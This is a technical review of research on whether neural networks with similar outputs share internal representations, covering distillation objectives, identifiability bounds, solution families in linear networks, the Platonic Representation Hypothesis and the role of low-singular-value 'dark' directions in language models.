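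Language models can give absurd continuations probabilities far below 0.00001. With τ at one in ten billion, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000000000005. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ can't be improved beyond logarithmic factors, so a better proof couldn't help much. They conclude that the bound gives no useful control in practice.

These are worst-case results, so a real pair of models may be much more alike than the results guarantee. Other researchers have found strong linear similarity after ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues say something besides the loss may cause this similarity, possibly the early phase of training.

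### Training a student on KL divergence or on logits

Distillation is a way to train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The usual method reduces the KL divergence between them. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with two alternatives, reducing the squared differences between the logits or the absolute differences. They used three datasets:

- The synthetic data consists of points along spirals in a plane, in seven classes. The hidden state has two dimensions.
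- CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes. The teacher was a ResNet-50, the students were smaller ResNet-18 networks, and the hidden state had 50 dimensions.
- SUB contains generated images of birds from 33 species, each with one altered attribute, such as the colour of the crest. The hidden state has ten dimensions.

They trained five teachers per dataset and five students of each kind per teacher. All the results are for test images or points.

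| Data | What the student matched | Accuracy | KL divergence from teacher | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | Probabilities (KL) | 99.9% | 0.046 | 77 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic | Logits (absolute) | 99.9% | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic | Logits (squared) | 99.9% | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities (KL) | 48.0% | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.515 |
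| CIFAR-100 | Logits (absolute) | 49.2% | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits (squared) | 49.3% | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.763 |
| SUB | Probabilities (KL) | 92.9% | 0.65 | 373 | 0.417 |
| SUB | Logits (absolute) | 92.2% | 0.15 | 34 | 0.993 |
| SUB | Logits (squared) | 91.9% | 0.17 | 32 | 0.994 |

The students trained on logits had representations much closer to the teacher's in every case. On the synthetic data and SUB, they also matched the teacher's output probabilities better, as measured by KL divergence, which the other students were trained to minimize. Those two comparisons therefore don't isolate the effect of unlikely outputs.

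CIFAR-100 comes closest to a fair comparison, because all three kinds of student had about the same KL divergence from the teacher. The KL students were slightly closer to the teacher by this measure, but their canonical correlation was lower by about 0.25. However, none of these students copied the teacher closely. The best example of a trained network with a small KL divergence and a dissimilar representation is the KL student on the synthetic data. It matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9% and had a KL divergence of only 0.046, but its canonical correlation was 0.58.

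On SUB, students can also lose information that a linear probe could recover from the teacher. Nielsen and colleagues had trained the teacher so that a linear probe could identify the altered attribute from its hidden state with 92% accuracy. Probes on the students trained on logits reached 75% (absolute differences) and 72% (squared differences). Probes on the KL students reached only about 6%, where guessing among the 33 attributes would give 3%, though the attribute could still be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Yet the KL students named the species most accurately, slightly better than the teacher, so a test of species predictions alone would have ranked them first.

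The teacher's logits can contain information about the attribute because logits for 33 species are more than enough to determine a ten-dimensional hidden state. But much of that information is in how the teacher ranks species to which it assigns very low probabilities, and copying that ranking hardly lowers a student's KL loss. In another test with a single teacher, students trained with the KL objective needed only three dimensions to match the teacher's species accuracy, while students trained on logits needed six. Giving the KL students more dimensions barely improved the attribute probes.

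Matching logits may not always be better. Nielsen and colleagues warn that a teacher's logits for unlikely outputs may be mostly noise, which the student would then copy. They have not yet tried the comparison on language models.

### What about earlier layers?

All the guarantees so far concern the last hidden state. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, prove a result about inner layers. Split each network into an encoder, which runs up to some inner layer, and a decoder, which does the rest. Suppose two networks have identical outputs, and that each decoder locally stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then the inner representations match up to a rigid transformation (a rotation, reflection or shift), with an error of at most

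c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between two inner states and c depends on the number of dimensions.

The proof follows an inner state of the first network through its decoder to the output, then backwards through the second network's decoder. Because the outputs are equal, this path ends at the second network's inner state for the same input. Each half of the path changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the whole path changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that nearly preserves distances must be close to a rigid map, which preserves them exactly, by a known theorem in geometry.

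A rigid match is stronger than a linear one because it doesn't allow stretching, but it requires strong assumptions. The decoder must be smooth and must never send two inner states to the same output. This excludes free directions at the inner layer, which are what could make two models with the same outputs differ inside. The limit on stretching also excludes the earlier example of a network that stores a cube, because the cube root is infinitely steep at zero. The inner states must fill a convex region, one with no holes or dents, and both networks must have reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

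Even then, the guarantee is weak unless the decoder hardly distorts distances. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so the error bound is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, which means the decoder can change distances by no more than about 0.14%.

Language models fit the assumptions poorly. A model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many texts, so its hidden states are separate points that can only approximately fill a convex region. Nelson and colleagues also treat the last hidden state as the models' shared output, but equal probabilities determine it only up to a linear transformation. Any stretching in that transformation would add to the distortion.

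The experiments support the general idea better than the specific bound. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on images of handwritten digits. They changed the activation function to control how much the decoders could distort distances. The less distortion they allowed, the better a rigid transformation aligned each pair's compressed representations.

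They also compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The best linear transformation left an average error of 13% of the largest distance between hidden states, and the best rigid one left 15%. They describe the linear match as excellent, but 13% of the largest distance could be a sizeable part of a typical one, because most pairs of states are closer together than the farthest pair. Their theory doesn't cover imperfect training, so it gives no guarantee for the inner layers of two models whose outputs are only close.

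## Which of the equally good solutions does training reach?

The solution that training reaches depends on what shapes the weights besides the training error. If only the training error shapes them, a network can end up with almost any hidden states that carry the information it needs, and in simple cases its starting weights determine which. A penalty on large weights can leave only one possible pattern of hidden states, apart from rotations. Large trained models have similar internal representations, but researchers disagree about how similar, partly because they measure similarity in different ways.

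### Four families of solutions

Braun and colleagues studied this exactly in linear networks with one hidden layer, for which they could write down every set of weights that fits the training data as well as possible. Such a network turns an input x into a hidden state W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. Besides the irrelevant and unobserved input directions from the first section, the inputs have relevant directions, which the network needs to predict the targets.

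Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the target for both is 1. The first coordinate is relevant, the second irrelevant and the third unobserved. Now take networks with two hidden units:

first unit = a·x₁ + u·x₃

second unit = s·x₂

output = v · (first unit)

These fit the data perfectly whenever va = 1. Braun and colleagues define four families of solutions, each by the sum of squares that its weights minimize in addition to the training error.

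| Family | What it minimizes | a | s | u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | Nothing more | Any except 0 | Any | Any |
| Least-squares | The combined matrix W₂W₁ | Any except 0 | Any | 0 |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden states on the training inputs, plus W₂ | 0.84 | 0 | Any |
| Minimum weight-norm | W₁ plus W₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping the signs of a and v, or rotating the hidden units, gives other members of the same family.

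The hidden states for the two training inputs are (a, s) and (a, −s). With a = 1 and s = 0, they are identical. With a = 1 and s = 5, they are (1, 5) and (1, −5), which point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.92), although both inputs have the same target.

Braun and colleagues describe the pattern of similarities with a table of the dot products between the hidden states of every pair of training inputs. General and least-squares solutions allow almost any table, including that of the elephant-shaped hidden states from the first section. The minimum representation-norm solutions all share one table, which the training data determines, and so do the minimum weight-norm solutions. Within either family, the hidden states on the training inputs can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

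The two tables usually differ. In the task about items in a hierarchy, the minimum representation-norm table shows more similar hidden states for items that are closer together in the hierarchy. The minimum weight-norm table reflects both the hierarchy and how similar the inputs are.

### Which kinds of robustness fix the hidden states?

Braun and colleagues proved that test error and robustness to input noise depend only on the combined matrix W₂W₁ in these networks, so neither favours the more orderly solutions. In the example, that matrix is (1, 0, vu), which doesn't contain s. Networks with the same a, u and v therefore make the same error on every test input whether s is 0 or 5, and noise in the inputs disturbs their outputs equally.

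Input noise with variance σ² raises the expected loss by σ²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁. Training with this noise therefore favours u = 0, which gives the least-squares family, but doesn't determine the hidden states. A nonzero u can give lower test error than u = 0 if the third coordinate varies in the test data and helps to predict the targets there.

Noise in the weights, by contrast, disturbs each layer separately. Random changes to W₂ are multiplied by the hidden state, so the squared error they cause grows with the squared length of that state. With a = 1, that squared length is 1 for s = 0 and 26 for s = 5. Changes to W₁ are multiplied by W₂, so a smaller W₂ reduces the error they cause. Braun and colleagues proved that, if the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the solutions with the lowest expected loss are exactly those with the minimum representation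 norm.

Weight noise doesn't constrain u, because the third coordinate is 0 in all the training inputs. So robustness to weight noise fixes the network's hidden states but not how it responds to unobserved directions. Robustness to input noise fixes that response but not the hidden states, and minimizing the weight norm fixes both.

### The same test with handwritten digits

Nobody has a complete list of solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues started from trained networks and changed their hidden layers. The networks had 1,024 hidden units and were trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The units were ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In one network, the team changed the hidden activations for 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. This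 shows that hidden activations can change a lot while the predicted digits stay the same, but the output probabilities may have changed.

For a stricter test, they trained networks from eight random starts and changed each one in four ways that preserve its output:

- They multiplied a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divided its outgoing weights by the same number.
- They added units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
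- They duplicated units and halved the outgoing weights of both copies.
- They changed input weights along directions that never occur in the training images.

None of these changes raised the test error without noise. With noise in the inputs, only the last change did harm. With noise in the weights, the first three made the networks deteriorate faster than the originals, while the last had no effect. Added units did harm because the noise made their outgoing weights nonzero, so their arbitrary activations reached the output. Duplicated units did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

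These results match the linear theory, but the team compared only solutions it had constructed, so the results don't show that ordinary training favours the robust ones.

### What the starting weights leave behind

Gradient descent changes a weight only if changing it reduces the loss. In the example, u never changes, because x₃ is always 0 in training. If the second hidden unit starts with no connection to the output, s never changes either. The weights a and v change, but when the training steps are very small, a² − v² stays constant.

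Suppose training starts with a = 2 and v = 0. Training must then end where va = 1 and a² − v² = 4, which gives a ≈ 2.06 and v ≈ 0.49. If it starts with a = 0.1 and v = 0, both end up very close to 1. A network that starts with all its weights small therefore ends near the minimum weight-norm solution. If s starts at 5, it is still 5 at the end. Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes the sum of the squared weights, would shrink s and u towards 0.

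Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for linear autoencoders in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Without weight decay, two runs from independent random starts keep different geometries no matter how much data they train on. Weight decay removes the difference, apart from rotations.

They also trained such networks on samples of different sizes. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs at any sample size met their thresholds for agreement on distances or nearest neighbours, nor did any of 500 pairs in the infinite-data limit. With weight decay or small initial weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

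Results for image classifiers were less clear-cut. Shi and colleagues compared the nine coordinates that feed each network's output layer. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both distances and neighbours. All 96 pairs without weight decay also agreed on neighbours, which the team hadn't predicted. Starting weights affected the distances, though less neatly than in the linear theory. Weight decay seems to influence which solution these networks reach, but some agreement appears without it.

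### Learning the same digits in a different order

A network's history includes the order of its earlier training as well as its starting weights. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether that order still has an effect after two networks have trained on the same data for a long time.

In each of 20 pairs, two small image networks started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits for 10,000 updates, with the same images in the same order. Mutlu counted a pair as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks had at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen pairs matched.

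The study measured internal similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the same kind of table of dot products between hidden states, computed after subtracting the average state. CKA is the cosine between the two networks' tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 when the tables are identical or differ only by a constant factor. The representation-history score is 1 minus the average CKA at two inner layers, so 0 means perfect agreement by this measure.

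The matched pairs scored 0.139 on average, ranging from 0.103 to 0.212. They still gave different answers on 3.06% of images, which is a lot for networks this accurate. After 10,000 updates, the two networks' error rates added up to 2.9%, and they disagreed on 2.74% of images. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so if these figures refer to the same images, the networks in a pair hardly ever made the same mistake.

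Longer training didn't remove the difference. In five pairs trained for 50,000 updates, the score was 0.190, though the rise from 0.153 at 10,000 updates wasn't statistically clear. The difference also didn't depend on learning separate sets of digits. When the two early tasks used upright and rotated versions of all ten digits, the score for matched pairs was 0.162.

Mutlu also trained new linear classifiers on the last hidden layer of each network. The average difference in accuracy between the two training orders was 0.09 percentage points with 500 labelled images per digit and 0.58 points with 50. Both networks retained the information about the digits, but it may have been slightly easier to extract from one of them when labels were scarce.

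The experiment shows that a difference between two networks can survive long training on the same data. It doesn't show how much of the score is due to task order, because no pairs learned the tasks in the same order with differently shuffled images. Ordinary shuffling might produce a similar score. All the networks trained without weight decay, the condition under which the linear theory predicts that the effects of training history should persist. Repeating the experiment with weight decay would test whether the difference still survives.

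### The case for convergence

Much of the evidence from larger models, however, suggests that different networks learn similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave vision models images from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representation of the captions resembled the vision models' representation of the images.

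Huh and colleagues measure alignment by nearest-neighbour overlap. For a given input, they find the inputs with the closest hidden states in each model, then compute the share that appears on both lists. The score for images and captions reached 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for the 1,024 pairs they used. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

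"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions. The linear theory supports the third reason most directly, if small weights count as simplicity. Adding tasks makes irrelevant directions relevant, so networks have to represent more of the same information. But it doesn't determine the geometry of the representation, because the output layer can still compensate for any invertible change of coordinates. As for size, the wider networks in the previous section had more similar representations, but their outputs were more similar too.

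Researchers at Imperial College London compared seven independently developed models that predict how atoms interact, and found that they organize atomic environments in similar ways. In another study of scientific models, reported by The Decoder, models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to the best model's.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) presents several methods for connecting parts of independently trained networks. One describes each hidden state by its angles to the hidden states of a shared set of examples. Two networks with different coordinates can then exchange information if their angles are similar. The method couldn't work if training picked arbitrary members of the general family, in which the angles can be almost anything.

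None of this rules out free directions. The models compared don't have the same outputs, and two models can share most neighbours while each stores something the other lacks.

### One pair of models, three scores

Suppose one model's hidden states for four inputs are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A second model has the same states with the second coordinate multiplied by ten, and its output layer compensates, so the outputs are identical.

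| Measure | What it compares | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical correlation | Coordinates after the best linear match | 1 |
| CKA | Dot products between all pairs of states | 0.28 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (one neighbour) | Which state is closest to each state | 0 |

In the first model, the nearest neighbour of (2, 1) is (2, −1), at a distance of 2. In the second, those two states are 20 apart, and the nearest neighbour of (2, 1) is the state that differs from it in the first coordinate. A researcher could call the two models identical or unrelated, depending on the measure.

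CKA can also fall while every point keeps the same neighbours. This happens when a nonlinear change stretches large distances more than small ones but keeps their order.

*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026) compares nine small language models trained from different random starts. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses hidden states as combinations of many features, on one of the models. On the inner layers of the others, it mostly did worse than predicting the average hidden state. After the best rotation of those states, it recovered 85% to 99% of their variance. The models would therefore look very similar under a measure that ignores rotations, but almost unrelated under one that compares raw coordinates. However, random noise with matching mean and covariance scored 94% to 98% in the same test, so the high score after rotation doesn't prove that the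 models' hidden states match text by text.

A good match between two networks' hidden states doesn't show that the networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one linear network's hidden states from another's. The quality of the fit depended mostly on which family of solutions the networks came from, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. Least-squares solutions predicted other networks best, because their hidden states can also retain irrelevant information.

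*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity, where functional similarity concerns the tasks that one could solve from a representation. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because two networks can apply different output layers to the same representation. Functional similarity doesn't imply representational similarity, because two models can discard different information that a task doesn't need.

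### Tests of the hypothesis in 2026

According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also found a link when they measured similarity with CKA, but most of it disappeared when they corrected for chance.

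CKA gives even unrelated representations a score above zero, and this chance level rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to compare. Gröger and colleagues estimated both effects by shuffling which caption belonged to which image. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and language performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

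In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour result. With 1,024 images and captions, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's was 0.135. When they searched 15 million pairs, it fell to 0.008. Among so many pairs, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model. In the larger collections, the overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

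The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also tested 55 language models. The newer ones didn't continue the upward trend when performance was measured on reasoning benchmarks, but they partly continued it on benchmarks closer to text prediction.

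Shi and colleagues argue that many of these conclusions conflict because the studies test for stronger or weaker forms of agreement. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on all neighbours, but not the reverse. Comparing the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million is also a much finer test than comparing the ten nearest out of 1,024.

Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can reverse a trend. In one family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA with vision models went from 0.68 to −0.85 when they corrected the highest score over all layers. At a fixed layer, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. Preprocessing had just as large an effect in another family, where leaving out a step that clips extreme values changed the correlation with size from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.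 Some of these families have only three sizes, so the trends are weak evidence in either direction. Shi and colleagues reasonably conclude that whether the overall geometry converges remains an open question.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the representations of language models on 800 reasoning problems. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. The earlier GPT-2 comparison found that the last layers were the most similar, but it used canonical correlation, which ignores linear stretching, and models from a single family. The theory allows models to differ by exactly this stretching in the last layer, and CKA penalizes it.

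Two models' representations had a higher CKA when the models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Untrained networks also scored higher with each other (0.864) than trained networks did (0.612), so a high CKA between two trained models can come from their architecture and shared inputs rather than from anything they learned.

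## Do language models use directions that the output layer barely reads?

Yes, directions that the output layer barely reads help to set a model's confidence, steer attention and carry information about earlier text. Changing one of these directions can still change the output through another part of the network. Researchers disagree about which of these functions matters most, partly because they use different thresholds for counting a direction as unread.

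### Ranking directions by their effect on the logits

The toy unembedding in the first section ignored one coordinate completely. In real models the effect on the logits is a matter of degree, and researchers rank directions with a singular value decomposition, which writes the unembedding W as a sum:

W = σ₁a₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the hidden state, and the matching a is the pattern of logit changes that a move along v produces. The v's are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the a's. The σ's are the singular values, sorted from largest to smallest. Moving the hidden state one unit along a v changes the logits by a vector whose length is the matching σ.

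Suppose four tokens have the unembedding rows (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Moving one unit along the first coordinate changes the logits by (1, 1, −1, −1), which has length 2. Moving one unit along the second changes them by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which has length 0.2. The two changes are orthogonal, so these lengths are the singular values of the unembedding matrix.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports that the 768 singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions that the unembedding barely reads. This is surprising because the model has so many tokens to tell apart that it could have used all 768 directions.

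### Setting confidence through normalization

The same paper finds that GPT-2 uses these directions. Each neuron in the model's last layer adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by the neuron's activation. For a few neurons, this vector is large and lies almost entirely in the directions that the output layer barely reads. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so these neurons probably do something useful.

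Directions that the output layer barely reads affect the output through the final normalization. As in the first section's example, increasing the hidden state's component along one of these directions makes the normalization shrink its other components, including those that determine the logits. This makes the token probabilities more even but hardly changes the ranking of the tokens.

To test this, the team replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the normalization scale frozen. Freezing the scale removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. According to Xu, about 80% of entropy neurons' effect comes through the scale in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B, compared with about 40% in the Pythia models. Xu also cites a later experiment in which researchers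 fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without normalization and found that disabling the entropy neurons no longer changed the loss.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a similar mechanism while studying the features that sparse autoencoders extract from hidden states. Most features are meant to be active rarely, but some are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these dense features were artefacts of training the autoencoder.

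Sun and colleagues found that only 0.4% of features in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B were clearly aligned with the unembedding's last ten singular directions. Three quarters of these were dense, and these dense ones made up 40% of all the dense features. Removing one of them from the hidden state shifted the entropy of the output (how evenly the model spreads its probabilities), and the shift was much smaller when the normalization scale was frozen. When they removed all the dense features' directions from the hidden states and trained a new autoencoder, it learned hardly any dense features, so these features do reflect something in the model. Removing some of the other features aligned with the last ten directions had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that these track other signals.

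### Later layers and attention

Before the last layer, an unread direction can also affect the output if later layers read it or attention carries its contents to later tokens. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied what unread directions do inside three LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Cancedda called the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values the "dark" subspace, which is 256 of 5,120 directions in the 13B model.

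The main function Cancedda found for these directions is to mark the first token of a text as an attention sink. An attention head collects information from the current and earlier positions in proportion to weights that must add up to 1, even when there is nothing useful to collect. Models put the spare weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In LLaMA2 13B, an early layer writes a very long vector at the first token, almost entirely in directions that the output layer barely reads. Later heads use this vector to identify the sink, and the last few layers erase it before the model makes its prediction at that position.

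Cancedda removed the dark directions after a chosen layer to test how much they matter. Removing them after the early layers raised the loss sharply and made the model's text repetitive. Removing them only at the first token also raised the loss, but swapping the dark components between texts did not cause a similar increase. The first token is the same in every text, so the swap left the attention sink intact while disturbing all the other positions.

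The dark directions mattered more than many that the unembedding reads better. In one test, Cancedda kept the dark 5% of directions and removed the 25% just above them after layer 12. The loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

### Why an unread direction may not be free

Suppose a language contains only two texts, "a-a" and "b-b". The token after the first letter is always a dash, so the model can give the same output after either letter. But to predict the third token, it must keep track of the first letter. A direction that the unembedding ignores is a convenient place to store it, because storing it there doesn't affect the prediction of the dash.

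*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) makes a general version of this argument. Two texts can have the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for tokens further on. A model that discarded this difference would predict those later tokens less accurately, so training for low loss favours keeping the difference.

The argument is clearest for data from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a token at each move. An ideal predictor keeps a list of each hidden state's probability and updates it with Bayes' rule after every token. This list determines the probabilities of all future tokens. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), researchers have found these lists encoded linearly in both transformers and recurrent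 networks.

A transformer's state at the dash doesn't have to contain a copy of the first letter, because attention can go back to that letter when the model needs it. Two models with the same outputs must both keep the letter, but they may store it at different positions and in different directions.

The argument also doesn't apply to the last hidden state, which only the unembedding reads. A component there that the unembedding ignores can change without affecting the output, except through normalization. In earlier layers, the loss on later tokens can constrain the same direction. Since each layer adds to the existing state, much of what the model stored for later use may still be present at the end, even though nothing reads it any more.

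### Reading the context from the dark subspace

Cancedda had expected the dark subspace to hold long-range information of this kind, but concluded that it mainly serves the attention sink. In October 2026, *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* challenged that conclusion with experiments on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiments all left the first token unchanged, so damage to the sink can't explain the results.

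In one experiment, the models read 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. Models normally predict the second half almost perfectly by copying. The researchers swapped the dark components between sequences in four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced copying accuracy almost to zero for a wide range of early and middle layers. A comparison swap used directions from the middle of the ranking, with enough of them to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, and it left copying largely intact. In Llama, the dark swap reduced copying accuracy less than in Qwen3-8B, but still more than the comparison swap did.

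Another experiment tested whether the models would answer from a passage that contradicts real-world facts. The researchers shuffled the dark components between the positions of each text in layers 20 to 23. The table shows how often the model assigned the right answer a higher probability than the alternative. For NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, the right answer is the one in the passage. Cities contains factual questions without a passage.

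| Model | Test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA | 98% | 99% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ-Swap | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ConflictQA | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Qwen, shuffling the dark components made the model much worse at using the passage but hardly affected its recall of facts. The Llama results point the same way but are much weaker, possibly because the dark component is larger in Qwen. When Xu measured the last hidden states of the base models in the same way, the dark 5% contained 69% of the squared length in Qwen3-8B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison shuffle matched the damage to ordinary text but not the size of the change, so size alone may explain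 part of the difference between the two models.

The study also uses the dark share of a hidden state's length to flag answers that may be made up. A low share suggests that the model is not relying on the text it was given. On its own, this score ranked an unfaithful answer above a faithful one 61% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% for guessing. The same score computed from directions in the middle of the ranking did so 50% to 57% of the time.

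### Small changes in the logits, large changes in the prediction

These findings concern indirect effects. Xu tested whether the same directions also affect the logits directly. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu replaced the last hidden state's component in the bottom 5% of directions with its average over other texts. For comparison, Xu made changes of equal length along random directions. Xu kept the normalization scale frozen, and no layers follow the last hidden state, so the test measured only direct effects.

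The changes along the bottom directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, as expected from the small singular values of those directions. But the KL divergence between the old and new predictions was several times as large as for the random changes. The most probable token changed in 25% to 48% of texts, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes. The average loss across texts rose by 0.17 to 1.23.

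The four-token example shows how this can happen. At the hidden state (5, 0), the first two tokens each have a probability of about 0.5, and the other two have almost none. Moving five units along the first coordinate changes the logits by a vector of length 10 but barely changes the probabilities. Moving five units along the second coordinate changes the logits by a vector of length only 1 but raises the first token's probability to 0.73. The second direction has a small singular value because it hardly separates the vocabulary as a whole, but it changes the relative probability of the two likely tokens.

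Logit distance counts all tokens equally and KL divergence nearly ignores unlikely ones, as in the earlier comparison of two models. For small changes, KL divergence is approximately

½ Σ p(y) (δ(y) − δ̄)²

where δ(y) is the change in token y's logit and δ̄ is the average change, weighted by probability.

Xu checked that the explanation holds in the real models. Early in web texts, the bottom 5% of directions contained 18% to 28% of the squared difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most probable tokens. Xu also replaced a text's bottom component with one from another text whose most probable token was the first text's second most probable token. In nine of the ten models, this typically moved the odds between the two tokens 15% to 54% of the way to the other text's odds, beyond the effect of random replacements.

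Most of the extra loss came from the most affected tenth of texts. In the typical text, removing the bottom directions raised the loss about as much as removing random ones. In nine models, removing the top 5% of directions raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom 5%. So singular values are a poor guide to how important a direction is, even though the directions with the smallest values are not the most important.

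### Do different cut-offs explain the disagreements?

| Source | Directions it examines | Share of the hidden state | Main function it reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | Last 10 in Gemma 2 2B | 0.4% | Confidence |
| *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* | Last 12 in GPT-2 small, last 40 in LLaMA2 7B | 1–1.6% | Confidence |
| Cancedda | Smallest singular values | 5% | Attention sink |
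| *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* | Smallest singular values | 5% | Use of context |
| Xu | Smallest singular values | 5% | Choice between likely tokens |

The cut-off explains much of the conflict between Xu's direct effect and the earlier work on confidence. The last dozen directions in GPT-2 have singular values near zero, so they can have almost no direct effect. A 5% cut-off includes many directions that the unembedding reads fairly well. In Xu's models, the mean squared singular value in the bottom 5% is 31% to 41% of the average over all directions, so a typical move there still changes the logits more than half as much as a move of the same size elsewhere. The singular values also show no gap at the 5% mark.

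A test on the two Qwen models supports this explanation. These models have two or three directions with singular values close to zero. When Xu left these directions out, the KL divergence rose from about 4 times that of random changes to about 8 times. The direct effect therefore comes from the rest of the bottom 5%, where the singular values are small but not close to zero.

Cancedda found that the dark subspace serves mainly as an attention sink, while *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* found that it helps the model use context. Both used a 5% cut-off, so that can't explain the difference, but their tests differed. Cancedda measured average loss on ordinary text, where predicting most tokens probably doesn't require copying or treating a surprising passage as true. The later study also found little harm to predictions on ordinary text. It changed four layers in a row, which gives the model less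 chance to compensate, and it tested newer models. The dark subspace may well serve both functions, at different positions in the text.

The later study's warning score also depends on the cut-off. It worked best with about 1.5% to 3% of the directions. It could fail with only eight directions, and in one model it got worse with 10%.

Two results on removing the bottom 5% of directions also conflict. According to Xu, the developers of HARP, a method for detecting false answers, found that this hardly changed the ranking of the tokens a model had generated. When Xu removed the same directions in Llama-3.1-8B on web text, the top token stayed first in 47% of texts, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length. The two evaluations used different prompts and scoring, but nobody has shown which difference matters.

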